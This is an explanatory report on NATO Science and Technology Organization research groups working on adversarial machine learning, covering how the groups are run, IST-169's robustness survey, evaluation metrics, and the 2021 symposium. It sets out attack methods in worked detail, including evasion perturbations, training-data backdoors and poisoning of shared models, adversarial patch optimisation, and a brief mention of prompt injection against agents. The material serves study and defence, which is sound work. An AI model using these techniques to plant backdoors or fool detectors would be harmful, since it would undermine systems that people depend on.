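# NATO Science and Technology Organization Research Groups on Adversarial Machine Learning

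## How NATO research groups work and what an attack on machine learning is

NATO member nations and some partner countries carry out defence research together through NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO). The STO has several hundred activities under way at any time, on subjects ranging from hypersonic flight to soldiers' diets. A few deal with adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. Machine learning software learns its behaviour from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Armed forces want to use it for tasks such as finding vehicles in radar images and detecting intruders on a network, which gives opponents good reason to try to fool it. One group, IST-169, focused entirely on the robustness and accountability of such systems. Others took up the problem through work on cyber defence, sensors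 and, more recently, generative AI.

All these groups are temporary, and their members keep their jobs in their home countries. This affects what the groups can study and how soon anyone reads the results.

### Who runs the STO and who pays

The STO reports to the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, through the Military Committee and the Conference of National Armaments Directors. A Science and Technology Board of senior national research officials, chaired by NATO's Chief Scientist, governs it. The board oversees the Chief Scientist's office in Brussels, a maritime research centre at La Spezia in Italy, and the Collaboration Support Office in Paris, which supports the multinational groups. NATO says its network can draw on more than 200,000 people. About 5,000 take part directly, according to the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Collaborative Programme of Work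 2024* (2024).

The three parts of the organization are funded differently. Customers pay for research at the maritime centre, and the Chief Scientist has a budget for studies and advice. The research groups belong to the third part, the Collaborative Programme of Work, which the nations support, mostly by contributing the working time and knowledge of people already employed in government laboratories, universities, companies and the armed forces. The NATO Collaboration Support Office likewise says in *The Collaboration Support Office* that nations contribute their own resources to joint research.

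According to the NATO Science and Technology Organization, nations fund the programme directly and pay for the researchers in it, though supporting organizations can also provide resources. A group therefore depends largely on what its members' employers let them contribute. Organizations also join through national channels. In Britain, the defence ministry's laboratory, Dstl, acts as sponsor for any UK body that wants to join, as it explains in *UK involvement in NATO science and technology activities*.

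Subject committees, long called panels, divide the work. There were seven in 2024, covering vehicles, human factors and medicine, information systems, operational analysis, systems integration, sensors, and modelling and simulation. The two most relevant here are Information Systems Technology (IST) and Sensors and Electronics Technology (SET). IST deals with command and control, communications, computing, cyber defence and intelligence systems, and lists artificial intelligence as a special emphasis. SET covers radar, optical, acoustic and magnetic sensing, including automatic target recognition, in which software decides what kind of object a sensor has detected. IST therefore handles classifiers that sort network traffic and SET handles those that sort radar images, although the mathematics of attacking them is much the same.

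The committee structure has been changing. The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *2024 Highlights* includes an eighth committee, for technology and science incubation. The organization's job advertisement, *Vacancy notification Staff Officer Capability Coordination Group (Air) 2026*, also gives eight, and describes new coordination groups meant to connect researchers with the people who develop military capabilities. Tampere Universities' *NATO STO 2026 Challenges Universities to Rethink Their Role*, a blog post written with AI assistance, gives nine, but NATO's own figure of eight is safer to use.

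### From an idea to a technical report

IST-221, a task group on defending machine learning systems against adversarial attacks, is a convenient example. A nation, scientist, committee member or NATO body can propose a group, but the proposal needs support from at least four nations to proceed. If the idea is still rough, the committee can first set up an exploratory team, which runs a small pilot study to determine whether the subject deserves a full group. Nations say at one of the committee's two yearly business meetings whether they will contribute people. Exploratory teams have at most a year, according to a 2019 letter in which Er relays information from Turkey's defence ministry. More developed ideas can skip this stage.

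At the start of 2024, IST had an exploratory team, IST-ET-125, on the evolving threat to coalition AI systems. Its subject is close to that of IST-221, but the published programme does not link the two. A link is more likely between IST-ET-127, on explainable AI in decision support, which was due to start in 2024, and the later task group IST-235, on explainable AI in defence and security.

The next step is a written Technical Activity Proposal, which sets the group's scope and goals. The committee must endorse it unanimously. The proposal then goes to the Science and Technology Board under a silence procedure, which means it is approved unless someone objects within two weeks. The approved proposal is the group's mandate. Because both steps require unanimity, a single nation can delay a group at either one.

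A research task group then has up to three years to do its work. Its members are national experts, who may run field trials or technology demonstrations as well as desk research. *NATO IST Paneli Devam Eden/Planlanan Faaliyetler*, the Turkish Ministry of National Defence's list of current and planned IST activities, dates IST-221 to 2024–2027, the full three years allowed. A group usually produces a technical report, which the STO posts online if the nations have cleared it for public release.

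A report can appear four or five years after somebody first had the idea, because it takes a year of exploration, three years of work and some months of editing. That is slow for this field. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024. The details of a task group's survey of attacks will usually be out of date when it comes out. The definitions, the test methods and what members learned about their own systems tend to stay useful for longer.

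Short meetings partly make up for the delay. The table lists the main activity types, with the NATO Science and Technology Organization's numbers for 1 January 2024.

| Activity | Abbreviation | What it does | Usual result | All committees | IST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory team | ET | Tests whether a subject merits a larger activity | A proposal | 63 | 8 |
| Research task group | RTG | Works on one problem for up to three years | Technical report | 199 | 25 |
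| Specialists' meeting | RSM | Brings specialists together on one topic | Proceedings | 15 | 1 |
| Symposium | RSY | Hears talks and posters on a broader topic | Proceedings | 15 | 4 |
| Workshop | RWS | Intensive exchange among experts | Proceedings | 14 | 1 |
| Lecture series | RLS | Teaches junior and mid-level scientists over two days | Educational notes | 10 | 0 |

Task groups made up well over half of the 343 activities in the programme that day. Some of the 343 were complete except for publication.

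### Reading the document codes

STO publication codes identify a document's type and origin. In STO-TR-IST-163, "STO" is the publisher, "TR" stands for technical report, "IST" is the responsible committee, and "163" is the number of the activity that produced it, a task group on machine learning for cyber defence. In STO-MP-IST-190, "MP" stands for meeting proceedings, and activity 190 was a symposium held in October 2021.

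IST numbers its task groups and meetings in one series, so you can't tell the kind of activity from the number. For example, IST-207 is a task group on large language models and IST-208 is a symposium on edge computing. Exploratory teams have their own series, marked "ET". When two committees share an activity, the code names both, with the lead committee first, so SET leads SET-IST-339. The code doesn't include a year, and higher numbers are only roughly later.

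The letters TR and MP matter in weighing a claim. A technical report (TR) is the joint product of a group that has worked together for years. Proceedings (MP) collect separate papers, each presenting only its own authors' views, so a strong claim in one paper does not commit the other participants, let alone NATO.

Some proceedings also contain a technical evaluation report. The organisers ask an expert to attend the meeting and then write this report, which reviews the papers and discussion, judges how well the event covered its subject, and recommends what the committee should do next. The report is one expert's appraisal and contains no new experiments, but reading it is often the quickest way to get an overview of long proceedings.

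### The kinds of attack

The field now relies on NIST's taxonomy of attacks, published in March 2025, for a common vocabulary. The taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attacker intervenes, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It lists three broad goals: stopping a system from working (availability), making it give wrong answers (integrity), and extracting private information about its training data or design (privacy). NATO's groups have worked mostly on integrity, since a target recogniser that returns the wrong label can do more harm than one that crashes.

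Evasion happens when a trained model is in use. The attacker alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The change is often too small for a person to notice, but it can also be visible. Vassilev and colleagues describe one experiment in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs to defeat a sign classifier, and another in which printed spectacle frames let the wearer evade a face recogniser or pass as somebody else. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a specific wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

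In data poisoning, which comes earlier, the attacker controls part of the training data and inserts or alters samples so that the finished model misbehaves. Some poisoning degrades the model's performance overall, while targeted poisoning causes wrong answers only on a few chosen inputs. In the "clean-label" variant, the attacker cannot change the labels, and every poisoned sample looks correctly labelled to anyone who checks. The first poisoning attacks, in 2006 and 2008, targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms and software that filtered spam. In model poisoning, a related attack, the attacker tampers with the model's parameters directly, for instance as the supplier of a ready-made model.

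A backdoor, or Trojan, is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Attackers usually plant one by adding a small pattern to some training samples and giving those samples the label they want. The model learns its ordinary task but also learns to associate the pattern with that label. The attacker can then trigger the backdoor by adding the same pattern to a real input. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require the attacker to alter both the training data and the later inputs. An attacker who can edit the training code can also plant a backdoor that way, which is a concern for any ministry that contracts out its model training.

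The danger of an attack depends heavily on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, model architecture and settings. Few real opponents know this much, and researchers study the case mainly to see how a system holds up against the worst possible adversary. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Even so, recent methods typically fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, for example knowing the architecture but not the parameters, or having data that resemble the training set.

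An attacker can also succeed without querying the target. The attacker trains a substitute model, uses full knowledge of it to build adversarial examples, and then uses those examples on the real target. They often work because different models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. Unlike a cloud service, a military target recogniser is not open to queries from the public, so these transfer attacks are probably the main concern from an outside opponent.

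For generative AI, which produces text, images or code, Vassilev and colleagues keep the categories of availability, integrity, privacy and supply-chain attack and add misuse, in which the attacker gets around a model's safeguards. The characteristic method is prompt injection, in which hostile instructions reach the model through the user's prompt or a document it reads. Prompt injection is more serious with agents, which are models that can browse the web or run commands, because they can act on the injected instructions.

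### Why small changes add up

Most technical work on evasion starts by limiting what the attacker may do. Write x for the original input, a list of numbers such as pixel values, and δ for the change. The attacker submits x + δ, under the condition

‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖, the norm of δ, is a measure of the size of the change and ε (epsilon) is the budget. The attack succeeds if the model labels x + δ differently from x. Without some such limit the problem would be trivial, since anyone can change a classifier's answer by swapping a picture of a tank for a picture of a tree.

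Three norms are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input, so a faint haze that changes every pixel of an image slightly is small in this norm. The ℓ₂ norm is straight-line distance. The ℓ₀ norm counts how many inputs changed, so a sticker on a sign is small in this norm because it changes few pixels, even though it changes them by a lot.

A toy example shows what an attacker can do with a tiny budget. A linear classifier with 100 inputs multiplies each input by a weight, then adds the results and a constant. It labels the image "vehicle" if the total is above zero and "background" if it is below. Suppose some weights are +0.1 and the rest are −0.1, and an image of a vehicle scores +0.3, so the classifier labels it correctly. The attacker may change each input by at most 0.05, which is an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.05.

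The best plan is to push every input in the direction that lowers the score: down by 0.05 where the weight is positive, up by 0.05 where it is negative. Each push takes 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 off the score, which is next to nothing. But there are 100 of them and they all pull the same way:

100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5

The score falls from +0.3 to −0.2, and the label flips to "background". No input moved by more than 0.05.

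Random noise of the same size would not do this. If a coin toss decided whether each input went up or down by 0.05, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.05. The chance that it would fall far enough to flip the label is less than one in a billion. A system can therefore pass every test with noisy images and still fail against an attacker who chooses the direction of each change.

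An attacker can move the score further when the model has more inputs. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs instead of 100, and each weight shrinks to 0.01, which keeps the ℓ₂ length of the weights the same. The same ε of 0.05 can now move the score by 5, ten times as far as before. Images have thousands or millions of pixels, and an attacker can change all of them.

The choice of norm matters just as much. If ε = 0.05 limited the ℓ₂ distance in the original example, the attacker could shift the score by only 0.05 in total, to +0.25, and the label would not change. Readers therefore need to know both the norm and the scale of the inputs to interpret a claim that a model is robust "at ε = 0.05".

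To choose which way to push each input, the attacker only needs to know whether its weight is positive or negative. A white-box attacker can read the signs directly from the model. A black-box attacker who can see the scores can find them in 101 queries, one for the original image and one for each of the 100 inputs, changed on its own. An attacker with a substitute model has to guess the signs, but doesn't need to get them all right. With 85 of the 100 correct, the score drops by 0.35 to −0.05, which is enough for the attack to succeed.

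To see how a backdoor differs, suppose the classifier has an extra input that is zero in all normal data. The attacker adds training samples where this input is 1 and the label is "background", and training gives it a weight of −1. On ordinary images the input contributes nothing, so accuracy is unchanged and a test on clean data cannot reveal the backdoor. When the attacker sets the input to 1, the score of +0.3 becomes −0.7.

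Over a short distance, a neural network behaves roughly like a linear model, with the slope of the network's error at the given input acting as the weights. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses this approximation to change the input in one step. Projected gradient descent, the stronger attack, takes many small steps and after each one brings the altered input back within the permitted amount of change.

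For a linear classifier, the defender can calculate exactly how large a change must be to flip the label. In the example, the sizes of the weights sum to 10, so no ℓ∞ change smaller than 0.3 ÷ 10 = 0.03 can do so. For deep networks, formal verification can provide this kind of guarantee but requires heavy computation. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most frequent answer, gives a provable guarantee for ℓ₂ changes, though usually only for some inputs. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, offers no proof but holds up comparatively well, though it usually lowers accuracy on clean data. Many other defences seemed to work until someone designed an attack specifically against them. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and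 another that broke thirteen published defences, so readers of any reported success have reason to check whether the testers designed an attack for that defence or only ran standard ones.

Real attackers may ignore the ε condition. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without optimising anything. Such changes can be very large by any of the three norms, and a proof of safety within a small ε does not cover them.

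## The robustness task group and its first survey, to 2021

IST-169's main publication from this period is *Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare* (2021), by de Marchi, Sharp and colleagues. It surveys ways to measure how well a model performs under adverse conditions. Hybrid warfare combines military force with other means, such as cyber attacks and disinformation. The paper won the best-paper award at an STO symposium in October 2021, and the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) also published it as one of its own reports.

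The group was probably approved by mid-2019, though the evidence is indirect. Yükseköğretim Kurulu's *NATO IST Panel Faaliyetleri* (2019), a letter from Turkey's higher education council, came with proposals for new IST work, some of which already referred to activities numbered 171, 173 and 178. STO numbers run only roughly in order of date, and a group may hold its first meeting months after approval, so 2019 is a best estimate.

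The group's leader is harder to identify. De Marchi is listed first on the paper, which NLR published, but the first author of a group paper is often the person who did most of the writing, not necessarily the chair. The other authors are Sharp, Melrose, Madahar, Kurth, Lange, Aktas, Martinel, Luotsinen and Solberg. Several have published other work from laboratories in different countries: Madahar from Britain's Dstl, Luotsinen from the Swedish defence research agency FOI, Lange from a US Navy laboratory in San Diego, Kurth from Fraunhofer FKIE in Germany and Martinel from the University of Udine in Italy. With the Netherlands, that makes at least six nations, including Sweden, which was then a NATO partner but not yet a member. Other nations may have taken part without having an author on the paper.

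### The missile that the detector ignores

The abstract of the NLR report seems to preserve the group's mandate. It describes what "this RTG" will do, as a proposal would but a finished paper normally would not, and it covers the background and the military need, both of which are headings on the STO's proposal form. The group's number does not appear, so the match is inferred from the subject and the date, which both fit.

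The proposers complained that many projects studied how to manipulate machine learning but too few studied how to build systems that resist manipulation. They thought more robust systems might require fundamental changes in how developers train, test and validate models. Commercial products particularly worried them, because a buyer may be unable to tell from the product how the seller trained it.

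Their example was a missile detection system that somebody might train to report nothing when one specific type of missile appears, in a model so large and complex that nobody could find the manipulation. This backdoor would be made entirely through the training data. The program code could be flawless, and reading every line of it would not reveal the backdoor, because the fault would lie in the millions of numbers that the model learned.

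Suppose a buyer tests the detector on 2,000 recorded launches, 100 for each of 20 missile types. A detector that misses every launch of one type and catches all the others scores 95%, which could pass for a good result. Breaking the score down by type would expose the problem, because the detector would score 0 out of 100 on the type it misses. So the seller needs to pick a missile of which the buyer has no recordings, or make the detector fail only when an additional trigger is present that the buyer won't think of. The first option is realistic, because recordings of an opponent's newest missiles are scarce, and those are the missiles a buyer most needs to detect.

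The mandate also covered systems in operation. Military sensors increasingly feed data directly into software for fast analysis, and an opponent who can predict what a sensor will pick up can prepare fake data for it without tampering with the model. Careful training does not prevent this. The proposers therefore wanted sensor input to be unpredictable enough to make such fakes difficult.

### Accountability as a record of the decision

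Accountability had a narrower meaning in the mandate than in most writing on AI. The proposers wanted a system to document each decision as it made it, so that someone could later verify that the decision was correct given the information available at the time. They were not asking which officer or company should answer for a mistake. Commanders would need these records to show why a system recommended a particular action from particular sensor inputs.

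Most machine learning products give an answer and little else, which de Marchi and colleagues call "take it or leave it" output. If a ship's system classified a radar contact as hostile and an inquiry examined the case six months later, the investigators would need the radar data as the model received them and the exact version of the model that was running. That version might no longer exist if the system had kept learning during the voyage. This is presumably why the proposers expected the largest changes in "dynamic" systems, which keep learning in use. They also expected the records to become too complex for people to follow as the systems grew, so a machine might have to read them.

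The two halves of the mandate depend on each other. A complete log records what the system received and how it responded, but not whether the input was genuine. If an opponent spoofed the radar, the log would show a sound decision even though the data were false.

### What counts as robust

The survey's definition of robustness comes from a draft of ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology. The finished standard, published in 2022, describes robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. The European Defence Agency, the NATO group's EU counterpart, also cites the 2022 standard for robustness in its list of trustworthiness properties.

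No test can cover "any circumstances", so a usable metric has to specify which circumstances it covers. De Marchi and colleagues separate four domains: input, operational, failure and adversarial. Judging by their names, the input domain of a radar classifier would be every grid of numbers of the right size, including pure static. The operational domain would be the small part of those grids that it meets in service, such as vehicles in certain terrain, seen from certain angles. The failure domain would be the ones among these that it gets wrong with no enemy involved, perhaps when snow covers the vehicles. The adversarial domain would be the further inputs that an enemy can produce with camouflage or a jammer, and the enemy may look for ones that the classifier gets wrong. A score in one domain is weak evidence of performance in the others.

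The survey treats robustness metrics as useful at every stage of a system's life. A developer can use a metric to compare two training methods, and a buyer can later write a minimum value for the same metric into a contract. Repeating the measurement after each software update would show whether the update had made the system less robust. These uses require everyone to calculate the metric in the same way, which has proved difficult.

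There is good evidence that robustness in one domain does not carry over to another. In *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*, a source for the NATO survey, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) tested classifiers against natural-looking changes, using generative models that represent each image as a short code. A small change to the code alters a meaningful feature, such as an object's shape, whereas a small change to the pixels only adds a faint pattern. They compared five classifiers on each of three image tasks, some trained conventionally and some trained to resist pixel changes. Resistance to the natural-looking changes correlated with ordinary accuracy but not with resistance to pixel attacks. A supplier could therefore report an excellent score against pixel attacks for a target recogniser that handles changes in lighting no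 better than its rivals.

### Three measures and one confusing convention

The survey's central measures are all based on pointwise robustness. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) defines the pointwise robustness of a model f at an input x, written ρ(f, x), as the size of the smallest change to x that alters the model's label. The paper measures size with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 100 inputs, the vehicle image had a pointwise robustness of 0.03.

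*Accuracy under attack* is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and goes on labelling correctly whatever change within the budget ε the attacker makes:

accuracy under attack = (images still correct under every change of size ≤ ε) ÷ (all test images)

*Adversarial frequency* is the probability that an input has an adversarial example within the budget:

φ(f, ε) = Pr[ρ(f, x) ≤ ε]

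*Adversarial severity* is the average distance to the nearest adversarial example, counting only the inputs where the model fails within the budget:

μ(f, ε) = E[ρ(f, x) | ρ(f, x) ≤ ε]

The vertical bar means "given that". Bastani and colleagues leave out inputs on which the model withstands perturbations up to ε, because they do not care how much more it could withstand. In their experiments, they set ε to 20 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

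The severity scale runs backwards. A small μ means that tiny changes are enough to fool the model, so a small number is bad and corresponds to what ordinary English would call high severity. Two invented models make this easier to follow. The distances to the nearest adversarial example for ten test images are:

Model A: 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 10, 10, 25, 30, 40

Model B: 1, 2, 15, 18, 20, 22, 25, 30, 35, 40

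| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency at ε = 5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Severity at ε = 5 | undefined, no failures | 1.5 |
| Frequency at ε = 10 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Severity at ε = 10 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Frequency at ε = 20 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Severity at ε = 20 | 9.0 | 11.2 |
| Average distance over all ten images | 15.8 | 20.8 |

At a budget of 10, Model A fails often, but only when the attacker uses nearly the whole budget. Model B usually withstands the attack, but when it fails, the attacker needs almost none of the budget. If both models label all ten images correctly before the attack, accuracy under attack is one minus the frequency, or 30% for A and 80% for B. If Model B mislabels one of the images whose labels the attack can't change, even without an attack, its accuracy under attack drops to 70%. Its frequency stays at 0.2 because frequency only measures whether the label changes.

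Bastani and colleagues regard frequency as the more important measure and use severity to separate models with similar frequencies. But the ranking also depends on the attacker's budget. Model A is perfect at a budget of 5 and Model B is not, but Model B is better on both measures at a budget of 20. Neither measure is much use for choosing between the models without some idea of what a real attacker can do.

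The NATO survey adds its own mistake here. Bastani and colleagues explain that when a model has high frequency and low severity, most of its adversarial examples lie about ε away from the original input, at the edge of the budget, as with Model A at ε = 10. When de Marchi and colleagues reproduce this explanation, they insert "[a very small]" before the distance, which reverses the meaning. The adversarial examples would then be very close to the original inputs, which is the worst case, while Bastani and colleagues were describing the mildest. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) repeats the explanation without the insertion and confirms that a smaller severity value means a less robust model.

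The literature that the group used is a second source of confusion. Buzhinsky and colleagues describe adversarial severity as the expected minimum distance over all inputs, with no budget, and count its independence from ε as an advantage. Model B scores better on this measure, by 20.8 to 15.8 (last row of the table), but Model A scores better on the original measure of the same name at ε = 10, by 9.0 to 1.5. A requirement for "a severity of at least 9" would be close to meaningless unless it also gave the formula, the norm and the budget.

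### How many rounds until the partners are fooled

Frequency and severity apply to a finished model under evasion attacks. For poisoning, the survey discusses an experiment on partners who train a model together. Tomsett, Chan and Chakraborty first presented the experiment in April 2019 in *Model poisoning attacks against distributed machine learning systems*. The NATO survey cites the September 2019 summary, *Investigating the robustness of peer-to-peer machine learning*.

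The experiment came out of a research programme of the US Army Research Laboratory and Dstl, working with an IBM-led consortium of universities and companies. According to DAIS ITA's *Final Report* (2021), the programme did basic research from 2016 to 2021 for coalitions, whose members may be unable or unwilling to share raw data. In federated learning, each member trains on its own data and sends only the model's parameters to a central server, which combines them. In peer-to-peer learning, members exchange parameters directly, without a server. This suits a battlefield where a central server would be an obvious target, but it leaves no central point for inspecting contributions.

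A dishonest member, or an enemy who has captured a member's equipment, can send parameters designed to plant an error. The survey's measure for this is the number of training rounds before the honest partners misclassify the attacker's chosen input. A higher count is better because it gives the partners more time to notice the attack.

A toy version shows what drives the count. Suppose ten partners share a linear classifier, and it gives a certain vehicle a score of +0.3, where anything above zero means "vehicle". One partner is hostile and always sends a model that scores the vehicle at −0.7. In each round every honest partner adopts the average of all ten models, and for linear models averaging the parameters also averages the scores. After one round the honest score is

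(9 × 0.3 − 0.7) ÷ 10 = 0.2

It then falls to 0.11, to 0.029 and, in the fourth round, to about −0.04. The partners now label the vehicle "background", so the count is four. If there were only four partners, one of them hostile, the count would be two.

Training on genuine data counteracts the attack. If each round of it raises the score by 0.05 after the averaging, the attacker needs nine rounds, and if it raises the score by more than 0.07, the attacker never succeeds. The attacker can also exaggerate. With no honest training to counteract the attack, sending a model that scores the vehicle at −1.7 reduces the number of rounds needed from four to two. The number therefore depends not only on the model but on the whole arrangement, including how many partners there are, how often they exchange models and how much the attacker exaggerates.

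The exaggeration also suggests a defence: limiting how much any one member can change the result. DAIS ITA's *Model Poisoning Attacks and Defences in Federated Learning* describes a method that caps the size of each update and keeps only the largest entries, which provably limits the attacker's effect on the shared model. In the toy version, suppose the honest partners treat any incoming model as at most 0.4 away from their own score. The hostile partner can then lower the average by only 0.04 a round, so honest training that adds 0.05 a round is enough to offset the attack indefinitely.

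The programme put this work at readiness level 3 of 9, which means a laboratory demonstration of the idea. Later research suggests that the concern was justified. Northeastern University's *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* found that attackers who held 5% of the nodes could make a backdoor work 42% of the time, while accuracy on clean data fell by no more than 2%. Crashing a few other nodes made the attack stronger. *Robust Peer-to-Peer Machine Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (Bouhaddi and Adi, 2025) examined several hostile members who back up each other's poisoned updates to get past honest neighbours' checks. Its defence held up well in simulation. A military coalition would still have to decide how to treat an ally whose updates look suspicious, which is partly a diplomatic matter.

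### Why the score depends on the attack

Pointwise robustness is the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and for a large network nobody can calculate it exactly in reasonable time. Testers instead run an attack and record the closest adversarial example it finds, but a better attack might find a closer one. The measured distance and the measured accuracy under attack are therefore never lower than the true values, so any error makes the model look more robust than it is.

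Bastani and colleagues showed how this misleads people. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and trained it further on adversarial examples from one search method. The network then looked more robust when they tested it with the same method, but not when they tested it with their own, more precise method, because it had learned to resist only the attack it was trained on.

The largest piece of evidence the NATO survey cites on this point is a re-evaluation of published defences. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) collected models from recent conference papers and attacked them all with one fixed package, AutoAttack, without adjusting it to any defence. For 49 models that always give the same answer to the same input, they compared accuracy under attack with the figure in the original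 paper. Accuracy was lower than reported for all but one model, where the two figures differed by 0.03 of a percentage point. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 models, and more than 30 points lower for 8 of those. They also tested nine models that use randomness as part of the defence, and all nine did worse than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

One defence for handwritten digits had a reported accuracy under attack of 64.25%, which AutoAttack reduced to zero. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, a defence by Zhang and Xu had one of the highest reported figures, 68.7%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 36.45%. Adversarial training, in the version Madry and colleagues introduced in 2018, fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, so it was the stronger of the two defences despite its lower published figure.

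Many of the original evaluations relied on projected gradient descent, which follows the slope of the model's error in small steps. Croce and Hein give two reasons it can fail. One is the fixed step size, which can leave the search stuck at a mediocre result however long it runs. Their version starts with large steps, checks its progress at set points, and halves the step when too few recent steps have helped, continuing from the best point found so far.

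The other is that the slope can vanish just because a model's scores are large, which can make the model look robust. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy, depends on the probability the model gives to the correct label. Suppose a model's raw scores for its three best labels are 500, 200 and 100. When the computer turns these into probabilities, the first comes out as exactly 1 and the others as exactly 0, because the true values are too close to 1 and 0 for its arithmetic to distinguish. The slope is then zero in every direction, so the attack can't use it to choose a direction. Dividing all the scores by 100, to give 5, 2 and 1, leaves the model's decisions unchanged but lowers the top probability to about 0.94, and the slope is no longer zero.

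Croce and Hein replace cross-entropy with a ratio that scaling cannot affect. For a correctly classified image it is

−(best score − second score) ÷ (best score − third score)

which gives −0.75 for both versions of the example. For one CIFAR-10 model the choice made all the difference. The attack that used cross-entropy left it with 89.48% accuracy, and the attack that used the ratio left it with none.

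AutoAttack runs both kinds, plus an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the label and a black-box attack that tries random changes to square patches of the image without using the slope. An image counts as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds. The mixture matters because each attack can miss weaknesses that another finds. On one model, the search for the smallest change achieved nothing, while the black-box attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

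Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, but the figures they report are only upper limits on a model's accuracy under attack. A formal proof can provide a lower limit. For one digit classifier, other researchers had proved that accuracy under attack is at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack found 93.96%, so the true value lies between the two. Hardly any of the other models had such a guarantee.

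This matters to the NATO group because a supplier's robustness figure depends as much on the attack used in testing as on the model, and a weak attack takes less compute and produces a better figure. The tests that exposed these failures also required the models or the code to retrain them. Several researchers did not reply to Croce and Hein or could not provide either, and a company selling a closed product has more reason to refuse. The re-evaluation covered photographs and handwritten digits under small pixel changes, so it does not show how far the figures for a radar or sonar classifier would fall.

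### The work that remained

None of the distance measures would reveal the failure of the missile detector described in the mandate. If the detector reports "no missile" every time for one type of missile, small changes to the input won't alter that answer, so its pointwise robustness on that type is high. It would also appear stable by adversarial frequency. Testing its accuracy would expose the failure, but only if the buyer had recordings of that type of missile.

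The group had also planned work more directly relevant to this problem. In what appears to be its mandate, it planned to study how somebody could train such hidden behaviour into a system and how developers could avoid this when training models. It also intended to work out what documentation must come with a system so that the customer does not become the victim.

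## The October 2021 symposium: physical attacks and poisoned data

IST-169's survey of robustness metrics won its prize at IST-190, a symposium the STO held on 5 and 6 October 2021. Most of the survey's measures concern small changes spread across a whole image. Another paper at the symposium, from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in Maryland, dealt with two attacks that an opponent could more easily carry out in the field. In one, the opponent prints a visible pattern, called a patch, and places it where a camera will see it. In the other, the opponent plants a backdoor in a model during training.

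### Two days on hybrid operations

The symposium covered AI, machine learning and big data for hybrid military operations. Major General Michael Färber of the German armed forces' communication and information systems command and Michael Wunder of Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, led it. NATO STO (2021) counted 200 participants from more than 20 nations, three keynote talks and 34 extended papers. The organisers wanted to establish the state of the art and find out where more research was needed. They invited officers as well as researchers, partly to keep the research focused on problems that matter in operations.

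Attacks on machine learning seem to have been a small part of the programme. The robustness survey and the APL paper dealt with them directly, but the STO's summary of the event mentions only the limitations of AI in general. It mostly treats AI as a tool that both sides in a hybrid conflict can use. It concludes that speed and precision will decide future combat, and that operators will need a common picture of many different threats and AI to "find the needles in multiple haystacks". The summary also describes the threat from combined hybrid technologies as real and calls for new and improved defensive tools. It doesn't discuss what happens if an opponent deceives those tools, which was the APL paper's subject.

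### How to make a patch

The early attacks on image classifiers slightly changed every pixel of an image. RAND, a US research institute, objects that an opponent can rarely do this, because it would mean injecting noise directly into somebody else's sensor. It credits Brown and colleagues with introducing a more practical attack in 2017, which uses a sufficiently large sticker with a colourful pattern and leaves the camera and software untouched.

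The pattern is the result of a search. Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, the APL study behind the symposium paper's figures on viewing angle, look for the patch q that maximises

E[ Φ(y | I, q, T) ]

Here I is an image, T is the position and orientation of the patch, and Φ is the probability the classifier gives to y, the wrong label the attacker wants. E is the average over many images and values of T. The search starts with an arbitrary pattern and pastes it into a batch of photographs at random places. It then calculates how to change each pixel of the pattern to make the wrong label more probable, adjusts the patch, and repeats with new photographs. Lennon and colleagues did this with 200 batches of 32 images for each patch. Because the patch is optimized to work on many images, the attacker can print it before knowing exactly what the camera will see.

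Size matters a great deal. The symposium paper reported that larger patches work better but are also easier to notice, so an attacker has to trade effectiveness against concealment. The APL team tried to ease this trade-off with semi-transparent patches, which Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain*, also describe. In a semi-transparent patch, each pixel is a mixture:

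new pixel = (1 − α) × scene + α × patch

where α is the opacity, from 0 for an invisible patch to 1 for a solid one.

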